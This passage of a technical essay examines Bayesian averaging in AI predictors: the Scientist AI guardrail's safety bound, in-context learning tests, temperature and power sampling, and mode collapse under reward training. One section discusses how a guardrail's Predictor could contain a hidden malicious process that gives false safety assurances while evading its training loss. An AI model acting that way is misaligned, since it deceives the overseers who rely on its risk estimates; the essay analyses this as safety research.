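The proposals matter because real networks are not fully coherent. Suppose a Predictor leaves the bearing out of its estimate unless the input mentions it, and outputs 0.08 when asked directly. If the Explainer proposes the worn bearing, the Predictor may give the correct 0.45, 0.60 and 0.10, which raises the answer to 0.325. If the Explainer proposes only voltage dips, the Predictor may put the risk without them at 0.14, when it should be 0.63. The average is then 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.14, which is still 0.08. The error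 comes from the Predictor, but the Explainer could have corrected it by proposing the worn bearing. An Explainer can also make a good answer worse by proposing statements that the Predictor handles badly.

A coherent answer can still be wrong. A Predictor that gives the bearing theory zero probability might coherently assign 0.95 to voltage dips and 0.05 to a software fault. Its answer is then 0.064 whichever way it is computed, because mentioning the bearing adds a term with weight zero. Only further training can restore the missing theory.

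### What the 2026 paper proves

The design relies on the Predictor coming close to the posterior, and much of the support for that is assumption.

| Claim | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| The loss is zero only at the posterior | A requirement for future designs |
| The Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all questions it receives | Assumption |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare | Proved from that assumption |
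| Size of the error with finite computation | Left to future work |
| Training rarely produces a dangerous Predictor | Proved, given conditions with informal support |
| Harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes | Out of scope |

The proof about confident answers relies on the convergence assumption. If the Predictor puts a risk below 5% when the posterior puts it above 10%, the two differ by more than five percentage points, and the assumption implies that such differences become rare among the questions the system receives in use. An AI system that searched for wrongly reassuring answers could still find some, and the paper excludes adversarial questions from its scope. The posterior itself may also be wrong if the data don't reveal a hazard.

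The safety bound addresses Predictors that have not yet reached the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing the guardrail, raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit compared with giving no answers. They group Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band among randomly initialized networks, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

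$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million, because the share of dangerous Predictors in each band, and therefore overall, is at most *C* × *R*. This doesn't show that *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either one in practice. Researchers could show that *R* isn't small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that it is.

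They expect *R* to be small because coordinated errors are rare. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to approve 100 harmful turns for each of 100 users. If each wrong approval had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

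Mode collapse is a clear case where errors are not independent. A Predictor that had lost the theory that constant flattery makes users dependent could approve all 10,000 turns because of that single gap, without any agent planning the errors. If 1% of training runs lost that theory, the chance of the whole pattern would be about 1%. According to the paper's appendix, the argument weakens if harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors can vary widely at a similar loss. Losing a rare theory may be such a direction, since underestimating a 1% risk tenfold raises the expected loss by only 0.014 nats.

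Even if the guardrail uses the exact posterior, many answers that are each acceptable can add up to a serious risk. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that such a guardrail keeps the total risk within the limit.

### The reply on hidden strategic actors

The posterior itself might give weight to theories that explain the data by a hidden strategic agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one, since Bayes' rule gives it no goals for its answers. If such a theory came to dominate, it would be visible in the Predictor's explanations and should make the guardrail more cautious, because a theory describing a malicious agent will predict the harm the agent intends.

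The remaining danger, in their view, is a malicious process in the network's weights that produces plausible explanations and false assurances of safety. Its output would depart from the posterior, so the training loss would penalize it and the safety bound would apply. The same holds if the Predictor assigns 40% probability to a hypothesis that contains an agent when the exact posterior assigns it 1%.

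The reply is convincing for theories that describe an agent and faithfully predict its actions. It is much weaker for the kind Christiano described, in which the agent chooses the theory's predictions and can set the predicted risk of harm to zero. If the exact posterior gave such a theory 40% weight, a perfectly trained Predictor would too, and the loss would show no error. Bengio and colleagues expect a broad prior to give little weight to mechanisms that could sustain a complicated harmful plan, but they offer this only as an intuition.

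## Language models: what next-token training averages over and what temperature changes

The networks trained on simulated pumps learn to average over faults because the simulator draws a fault for every example. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns from text written by people rather than examples generated by a simulator. It reads one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It is trained on the token that came next, with the same log loss as a prior-data fitted network.

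### An average over writers

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, works out what this loss measures. Let *p* be the distribution of texts and *q* the model's distribution. The logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its next-token probabilities, so the divergence between *p* and *q* splits up in the same way:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

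Here *x*₍<*t*₎ is the text before position *t*. Apart from finite-sample error, next-token training therefore minimizes the forward KL between distributions over whole texts.

Now suppose that every text comes from a source *s*, meaning a certain kind of writer producing a certain kind of document. The ideal next-token probability is then

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_s p(s \mid x_{<t})\, p(x_t \mid s, x_{<t})$$

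The ideal language model's next-token distribution is a posterior predictive whose hypotheses are the possible sources of the text. It averages over what each source would write next, weighting each source by its probability given the text so far.

For example, suppose 80% of the texts that open with "Pump 3 stopped again last night because of" are maintenance logs and 20% are advertisements for voltage regulators. If the logs continue with "voltage" 40% of the time and the advertisements always do, the ideal probability of "voltage" is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.52. Now suppose the text starts with "Tired of downtime?", a sentence 50 times more common in the advertisements than in the logs. The advertisements' weight rises to 93% and the probability of "voltage" rises to 0.96, although nothing about the pump has changed.

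Averaging over writers is therefore different from averaging over theories of the world. As Aboulalaâ points out, nothing in the training objective depends on whether a statement is true, so a high probability means only that a text is typical. If most writers share a mistake about pumps, a perfect language model repeats it as often as they do. The two averages agree only when what writers say depends reliably on the facts. For example, in a large collection of logs that record what each inspection found, the best prediction of the next word is also the best prediction about the pump. The 2026 Scientist AI design separates facts from claims in its training data because most text doesn't track the facts this reliably.

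As with rare hazards, training only weakly penalizes a model for neglecting rare writers. Suppose a source accounts for 1% of documents and the model gives it only a thousandth of that share. The average loss rises by 0.06 nats per document, or 0.00006 nats per token if each document has 1,000 tokens.

### The martingale test

Researchers can check whether real models come close to Bayesian averaging by putting data with a known structure, such as coin flips, in the prompt. The network's weights stay fixed, so the model can adjust to the data only while processing the prompt, which is called *in-context learning*.

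Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, built a test on what happens when a model continues the data by itself. If the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian reasoner's prediction for the next observation *Z* must equal its prediction for any later one:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

This is the *martingale property*. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 7 of 10 flips. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, the probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12, or 2/3. If the reasoner invents an eleventh flip by sampling from its own prediction, the probability becomes 9/13 after an invented head and 8/13 after an invented tail. Weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, these average 2/3, as they should, since an invented flip contains no information about the coin. A model that moved to 0.80 and 0.60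 instead would average 0.73, raising its estimate without new data.

Falck and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company generates the other 50 results with a language model that violates the property, the prediction for a patient can depend on whether the model generates that patient's result first or last.

The experiments tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and some also included GPT-4. The data were flips of coins with three different biases, numbers drawn from a Gaussian, and verbal descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures were more frequent when they generated 100 more. On the Gaussian data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed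 from the Bayesian reference in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient data.

Falck and colleagues also measured how fast a model's uncertainty about the coin shrinks as it sees more flips. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to that rate. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence for this than they look. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will do so in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip ones. Falck and colleagues make this point and rely mainly on shorter continuations. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because a model that had collapsed onto the hypothesis of a fair coin and always answered 0.5 would satisfy the martingale property.

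The test assumes a predictor that averages over possible biases of one unchanging coin. A good predictor of text instead averages over people who write down coin flips, some of whom may invent their flips, avoid long runs or switch coins halfway. It can therefore fail the test while averaging correctly over its own hypotheses. The failures still matter to anyone who wants an average over theories of the coin, because they show that these models don't reliably provide one.

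### Later coin-flip experiments

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, but they examined only whether predictions for the next flip change as Bayes' rule requires, without considering the order of the data.

Every model tested favored heads before seeing any coin flips. Models without *instruction tuning*, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing example flips in the prompt worked better than stating the bias. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not remove all the error.

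Gupta and colleagues then used sequences of 100 flips in which the coin's chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. The models followed the change faster than a reasoner who counts all flips equally. Their predictions fitted a modified form of Bayesian updating that multiplies the counts of earlier heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip. At γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, equivalent to a memory of 1.4 to 11 flips.

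Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, but a memory of 11 flips or fewer is a large departure from inference about a fixed coin. However, the coin did change in these sequences, and a reasoner who suspected that it might would also discount old flips.

The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest, because the discounted rule satisfies the martingale property. Suppose the counts are 6 heads and 2 tails, so the predicted probability of heads is 0.75, and γ is 0.5. A head moves the prediction to 0.80 and a tail moves it to 0.60, and the average weighted by their predicted probabilities is still 0.75. A model can therefore pass the coin test of Falck and colleagues on short continuations while weighting recent flips far more than old ones.

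*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, by showing them 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn. Small models' answers generally stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models distinguished the coins more clearly but often overshot, moving toward 0 or 1 when the correct answer was much more moderate.

Poor priors, to which Gupta and colleagues attribute most errors, can't explain this overshoot. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the Bayesian answer is 0.745, and a prior equivalent to ten extra heads would raise it only to 0.77. Discounting old flips can't explain it either, because that makes predictions vary more but leaves their average near the coin's true bias. Instruction tuning is one possible cause. It often includes reward training that reduces the diversity of a model's outputs, and Falck and colleagues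 also suspect it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Samanta and colleagues also tested predictions that depend on a hidden cause. In one task, a model saw 50 film ratings from a user of one of four known types and had to predict the user's rating of another film. In another, a model judged how urgently patients needed care when some exaggerated their symptoms and others played them down. Larger models were better at identifying the user's type or the patient's style, but they didn't fully use this information, and their predictions didn't reliably improve. In the medical task, they tended to rate moderately urgent cases too close to the extremes.

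### Temperature applied to hypotheses

The tests so far concern the probabilities that a model outputs. Software that draws text from a model usually adjusts these probabilities first with a *temperature* T, raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Only T = 1 leaves the distribution that the model learned unchanged. As T approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most likely option approaches 1, and as T grows, all the options become closer to equally likely.

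The table shows how this would affect the weight of an agent-containing hypothesis. The first two columns describe the same posterior, in which the agent has a weight of 0.40, but the second column lists the sixty honest theories as a single theory.

| Temperature | Agent 0.40, sixty honest theories 0.01 each | Agent 0.40, one honest theory 0.60 | Agent 0.01, one honest theory 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
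| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

With the same risk estimates as before (0.30 from the honest theories and 0 from the agent's), the averaged risk in the first column falls from 0.18 at T = 1 to 0.01 at T = 0.5, and rises to 0.27 at T = 2. A high temperature weakens the agent in that column but makes the agent in the last column nine times as influential. The agent's weight depends on how the honest theories are listed unless T = 1.

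Temperature also distorts direct answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.325 when an operator asks whether the pump will be damaged. At T = 0.5, it outputs "yes" 19% of the time, and at T = 0 it always outputs "no". Operators can avoid this by reading the model's probability for "yes" instead of sampling a word.

### Single tokens and whole texts

For a text of many tokens, software normally applies the temperature to each token in turn. This doesn't sharpen the distribution over whole texts by the same amount.

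Suppose a model's report on the pump begins "Bearing" with probability 0.4 and "Voltage" with probability 0.6. "Bearing" has only one possible continuation, while "Voltage" has six equally likely ones, each naming a different time of night. The complete bearing report then has probability 0.4, and each complete voltage report has probability 0.1.

Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and renormalizes them. Squaring the probabilities of whole reports gives 0.16 for the bearing and 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for the six voltage reports combined, so the bearing's share rises from 0.4 to 0.73. Squaring the probabilities of the first word instead gives 0.16 for the bearing and 0.36 for voltage, so the bearing's share falls from 0.4 to 0.31.

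Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature at each token and sharpening the distribution over whole texts differ in general. To weight a candidate token, whole-text sharpening raises the probability of each possible continuation to a power and then adds the results, whereas low temperature adds the probabilities first and then raises the sum to that power. Whole-text sharpening therefore favors a token with a few very probable continuations over one with many less probable ones. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) likewise describes low temperature as a local change at each token and whole-text sharpening as a global reweighting.

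Sampling from the sharpened distribution over texts is difficult because rescaling it exactly would require a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that needs only ratios of probabilities. The program generates a block of tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and has the model rewrite everything after that position. It then decides whether to keep the new version. After several rounds of rewriting, it moves on to the next block.

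If the rewrites come from the model at T = 1, the program accepts a new version with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{p(\text{new})}{p(\text{old})}\right)^{1/T-1}\right\}$$

In the pump example at T = 0.5, the sampler always accepts a change from a voltage report to the bearing report, because the bearing report is four times as probable. It accepts the reverse change one time in four. After enough steps, it holds the bearing report 73% of the time.

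Karan and Du tested this on small models by sharpening the distribution over whole texts at T = 0.25. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematics, on competition problems (MATH500), programming tasks (HumanEval) and difficult science questions (GPQA). The last row shows the same model after reward training on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
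|---|---|---|---|
| No sharpening | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Sharpening each token | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpening whole texts | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reward training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Most of the gain comes from ordinary low-temperature sampling, but sharpening whole texts adds several points on each test and brings the model's scores close to those of the reward-trained version. Given many attempts at each mathematics problem, the sharpened model solves as many problems as the unsharpened one, while the reward-trained model solves fewer. The sharpened model therefore keeps some variety in its answers, but a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, so this result doesn't show that different answers keep their original proportions.

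The method generates almost nine times as many tokens as normal sampling on the mathematics problems. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sequential Monte Carlo method that has the same target but runs at close to normal speed. It sharpens each token's distribution and then corrects the result with importance weights. In the pump example, a bearing report would get six times the weight of a voltage report, which restores the share of 0.73.

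### When sharpening helps

These benchmark results might seem to favor sharpening over averaging. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, show that they depend on a condition. Let α = 1/T, let *P* be the probability that a sampled answer is correct, and let δ be the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. Then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P\,(1-P)\,\delta$$

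A little more sharpening raises accuracy if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative. In the pump example, if the bearing is at fault, sharpening whole reports to T = 0.5 raises accuracy from 40% to 73%. If the voltage is at fault, accuracy falls from 60% to 27%, because the most probable single report is wrong and the correct diagnosis is spread over six wordings. As α grows without limit, accuracy depends only on whether the single most probable answer is correct.

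Xiao and colleagues tried five values of α on 20 mathematics problems and found that the best value varied from problem to problem. Their method therefore adjusts α for each question, and they report that it consistently beats a fixed value. Because the correct answer isn't known when the method is used, it relies on agreement among the model's own samples. Agreement is a reasonable guide when errors are scattered, but a popular misconception would also produce it. Even well-chosen sharpening could be a problem for a guardrail, because sharpening is meant to make one answer more likely to be right and may suppress a rare but serious hazard.

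### Averaging over theories that a language model writes

A language model can also supply theories for a separate program to average. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, starts with a problem described in ordinary words and has a language model write many candidate statistical models for it as computer code. For each candidate *m*, standard software computes an approximate posterior for the quantity of interest *z* and estimates how probable the candidate makes the observed data *x*. The final answer is a weighted average over *N* candidates:

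$$p(z \mid x) \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\, p(z \mid x, m_n), \qquad w_n = \frac{p(x \mid m_n)}{\sum_{k} p(x \mid m_k)}$$

The language model provides the prior, since the more often it generates a theory, the more times that theory appears in the sum. The weights then reflect how well each theory predicts the data. Theories that are popular among writers still start with an advantage, but enough data can outweigh it, which doesn't happen when a user just asks the language model for an answer.

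In one experiment, Domke used 22 days of weather, eight of them rainy, including the last three, to predict whether it would rain the next day. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 1,024 candidate models, of which 960 worked. Many treated the days as independent and gave a chance of rain near 0.36, while others expected each day to resemble the one before and gave about 0.67. The plain average of all the candidates' predictions was 0.573. The weighted average was 0.793, because a single candidate that modeled patterns over several days had most of the weight.

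The weights were often this uneven. In a problem about opinion polls, one candidate got essentially all the weight. In another, about the density of gold along a rod, only 71 of 16,384 candidates worked on the larger data set, and again one dominated. The weighted average was clearly better than the plain one for the gold problem, but not for the polls or a problem about city temperatures. With 20 coin flips, however, many candidates contributed.

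When one theory dominates an average, the data may really favor it, so the dominance isn't necessarily mode collapse. But Domke's weights rely on approximate lower bounds, and if the bound is looser for some candidates than for others, the wrong one can get the most weight. Some good candidates probably got too little weight because the modeling language Stan doesn't rescale certain truncated distributions.

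The sum also includes only theories the language model has written. Domke shows that the number of candidates needed for a given accuracy grows with the mismatch between the prior and the posterior, so the language model's prior has to be broad. If the language model never writes the best theory, the weights on the others still add up to 1, so they don't show that it is missing.

Sampling the candidates at a temperature below 1 would make common theories more common and rare ones harder to find. Reweighting could in principle correct for this, but it requires the probability of each candidate. That probability is impractical to compute because Domke's language model generates reasoning text before the code, and many different reasoning texts can lead to the same code.

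## How reward training narrows a language model

Reward training, which developers apply after a model has learned to predict text, changes the network itself, so its answers can be narrow even at T = 1. A low temperature, by contrast, sharpens the model's output only during sampling. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the reward comes from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a program checks each answer, usually to a mathematics or coding problem, and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

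### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training on reward alone can pull a model far from normal language. Most methods therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, π_ref. If π is the model in training and r(y) is the reward for a text y, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

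$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

with Z scaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into J, π_ref cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on π, so J is highest when π equals π\*. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as minimizing the reverse KL to π\*, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes.

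The optimum has the form of a posterior, with π_ref as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. Suppose the original model names the three theories about the pump with their prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward for each is the logarithm of its likelihood. With β = 1, the optimum is the exact posterior of 50%, 45% and 5%. With β = 0.1, each likelihood is raised to the tenth power, as if the operators had seen the same evidence ten times, and the probability of the worn bearing rises from 45% to 97%.

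Real rewards are rarely log-likelihoods. They measure what people like or what a checker accepts, and β determines how strongly this counts:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, the odds don't change. Suppose an agent-containing hypothesis starts with a weight of 1% and earns 0.5 more than the honest alternatives because raters find its text a little more persuasive. Its odds rise by a factor of 148, so a perfectly trained model would give it a weight of 60%.

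### Targets that are already peaked

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines the model that training would produce if it reached the optimum. Developers often set β near 0.001. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal model favors the higher-reward answer by about 10⁴³ to 1. A difference that small could easily be noise in the reward network.

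A larger β reduces this effect, but no single value suits every pair of answers. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one good answer had an original probability of 1.7% and a reward of 0.75, and another had a probability of 0.26% and a reward of 1. The odds formula predicts that the preference switches from the first to the second as β falls below 0.13. The simulated switch came between 0.15 and 0.10.

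*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because π\* gives a nonzero probability to every answer the original model could produce. The proof is correct but doesn't help much in practice, because a nonzero probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, which is too small for the answer ever to be sampled.

GX-Chen and colleagues also criticize what happens when correct answers receive equal rewards. A correct answer that was rare in the original model stays rare relative to the other correct answers, whatever the value of β. They call a target multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By the standard of Bayesian averaging, however, the target is right to preserve these relative probabilities, because evidence that supports two hypotheses equally should leave their prior odds unchanged. Only unequal rewards distort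 the average, unless they happen to track the likelihoods.

### Correct answers lost on the way to the target

Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and a KL penalty, the target distribution keeps all correct answers in the same proportions to one another as in the original model. If a trained model has lost some of them, it has not fit the target accurately.

The objective does little to prevent such losses. Under the formula for J, a model that covers only a share *w* of the target scores β × (−log *w*) below the best possible. With β = 0.001, dropping 99% of the target lowers the score by 0.0046, about as much as getting one more question in 200 wrong. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that as β shrinks, the target approaches the original model with the wrong answers filtered out, which preserves all the variety among the correct ones. But the reward dominates the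 gradient, so training increasingly resembles plain reward maximization. Some developers set β to 0, which makes every distribution over correct answers score equally well.

Suppose a model proposes valve settings for routing water around the broken pump. It proposes a familiar plan that works 40% of the time, an unusual plan that also works 10% of the time, and a plan that fails the other 50%. Training rewards the two working plans equally and has no KL penalty. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score for each plan, and training follows the exact gradient in small steps. Each working plan's score then rises in proportion to the plan's current probability, so the familiar plan's score rises four times as fast at first. By the time 99% of the model's answers work, the familiar plan is about 30 times as likely as the unusual one, up from 4 times.

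d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe the same feedback. They also explain why it is hard to reverse: as a correct answer becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in a training batch and its expected effect on the gradient approach zero. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse to maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty merely opposes. They propose dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which cancels the familiar plan's head start.

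An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues probably also shows this second kind of loss. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty collapsed onto a single number, usually the 1 that the original model preferred. The optimum would have kept both numbers at their original odds, so it explains the collapse only if the original model hardly ever wrote 2.

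### How much variety trained models lose

Researchers often evaluate RLVR with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time, and training raises the first to 100% and lowers the second to 0%. Pass@1 rises from 20% to 50%, while pass@16 falls from 97% to 50%.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, both in solving mathematics problems and in writing database queries. Training with the usual penalty, or with none, raised single-attempt accuracy but often lowered pass@k below the original model's. The trained models could solve only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training.

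Pass@k doesn't show whether a model can solve one problem in several ways. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, in which the checking program also identifies which solution a model has found. Its five domains are graph coloring, arithmetic puzzles, Python code, algebra and planning under constraints. They measure the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. If *q*₍*c*₎ is the share of correct answers that use solution *c*, this diversity is

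$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

The diversity score is 0 if every correct answer is the same and ½ if two solutions are equally common. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR algorithms on each of five domains, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the Python domain, the original model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22.

They also tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, without training them further. These models solved 99.1% of the problems at the first three difficulty levels, but their average diversity was only 0.23. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a diversity of 0.57 but answered only 27% of the problems correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 of the harder graph-coloring problems eight times each. Every answer was correct, but the eight answers to a problem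 contained an average of only 1.16 different colorings. More sampling added little, and even 512 attempts per Python problem found less than 2% of the known solutions.

Comparing small models before and after training gives good evidence that RLVR narrows them. The leading models are also narrow, but their results don't show why, because nobody outside the companies can test the same models before reward training. Choosing a graph coloring also differs from explaining a pump failure. The valid colorings are equally good, so a model that always returns the same one makes no factual error, whereas at most a few of the competing explanations for a pump failure can be true.

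### Convergence between models

Users could restore some variety by combining models that have narrowed onto different answers. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that two models together cover more correct solutions on ModeBench than either does alone.

It may help less with scientific hypotheses. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers to interpret results and propose hypotheses in two natural sciences. The models' hypotheses had similar meanings in both kinds of task. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different language models give similar answers to open-ended requests, and that individual models repeat themselves.

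Bisht and colleagues describe their result as consistent with narrowing by reward training, but we would also expect it from models that learned from the same scientific literature. In either case, the average over hypotheses leaves out any theory that all 12 models omit, because combining their answers can't restore it. Bisht and colleagues point out that agents that criticize or rank hypotheses can't restore it either, because they choose among samples that a model has already drawn.

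The people who rate answers may also contribute. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes part of the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar, typical text. The optimum derived above shows how this would work. Suppose raters add a bonus of *c* log π_ref(y) to the reward that an answer deserves, so that more typical texts score higher. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+c/\beta}\; e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

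If *c* equals β, the original probabilities are squared in the training target. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole texts to T = 0.5. Because this narrowing is part of the target, fitting the same ratings better wouldn't remove it. *Verbalized Sampling* instead changes the prompt, asking the model to write several answers with a probability for each.

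### The case for narrowing

Reward training can reduce diversity just by removing errors. In the valve example, two answers drawn from the original model differ 58% of the time. If training removes only the failing plan, the working plans have shares of 80% and 20%, and two answers differ 32% of the time, even though the working plans' shares relative to each other haven't changed. The measure of d'Aliberti and colleagues counts only correct answers, so it is 0.32 both before and after training. Counts of distinct words or meanings across all answers can fall when training has only removed errors, so an improvement can look like a collapse.

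Most users want one correct answer, and a narrow model is often better for them. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both directions of the KL penalty on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The reverse KL worked better, probably because the forward KL kept the outputs more random than was useful.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) even argues that a mode-seeking objective preserves more of a model's existing skills. It considers a model with an old skill and a new one. Training the model to imitate examples of the new skill minimizes a forward KL to those examples, which can pull probability away from the old skill. Reward training can improve the answers that the model already samples for the new task without changing the old skill. But this argument concerns skills used on different tasks, and the 15% of problems lost in *The Choice of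 Divergence* show that reward training can cause forgetting too.

Greater accuracy doesn't always require less variety, however. In several of the experiments below, models improved on both.

### Remedies and the distributions they aim for

The table shows the results different methods would produce in the valve example, with β = 0.1 for those that include a penalty. The second row comes from the simplified gradient calculation, and the later rows give each method's exact optimum.

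| Training | Familiar plan | Unusual plan | Failing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Reward only, stopped when 99% of answers work | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Usual KL penalty | 80% | 20% | 0.005% |
| Forward-KL penalty | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Matching the filtered original model | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Raising rewards of rare correct answers | 50% | 50% | 0.003% |

A *forward-KL penalty* replaces KL(π‖π_ref) with KL(π_ref‖π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that this gives a different optimum:

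$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability now grows much more slowly with the reward, so the failing plan keeps about 5%. The odds between the two working plans are still 4 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty does not, in general, minimize a forward KL to any fixed target, so the usual intuition about mass-covering objectives may not apply.

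In practice, a forward-KL penalty can still help. *The Choice of Divergence* applies it only to questions that the original model almost always answers correctly. The original model writes one answer to each of these in advance, and the new model keeps training on those answers while it learns from rewards on the harder questions. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k compared with GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm. The penalty doesn't apply to the harder questions, so the method protects variety mainly on questions the model already answered reliably.

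How well each direction of KL works also depends on the distribution the penalty compares the model with. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked much better, but it compared the model with a rough adjustment of the model's current output. Reverse KL made the model copy that adjustment too closely.

Kruszewski and colleagues define the target by removing the wrong answers from the original model's distribution and keeping the proportions of the correct ones. They then train a new model to match this target by minimizing an α-divergence. They tested the method on theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Low values of α, near the forward KL, gave the best pass@256 of all the methods compared, while values near the reverse KL gave high pass@1. Because the target stays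 the same throughout, this is the clearest evidence that the choice of divergence affects the fit. However, pass@k scores don't show whether the correct proofs kept their original proportions.

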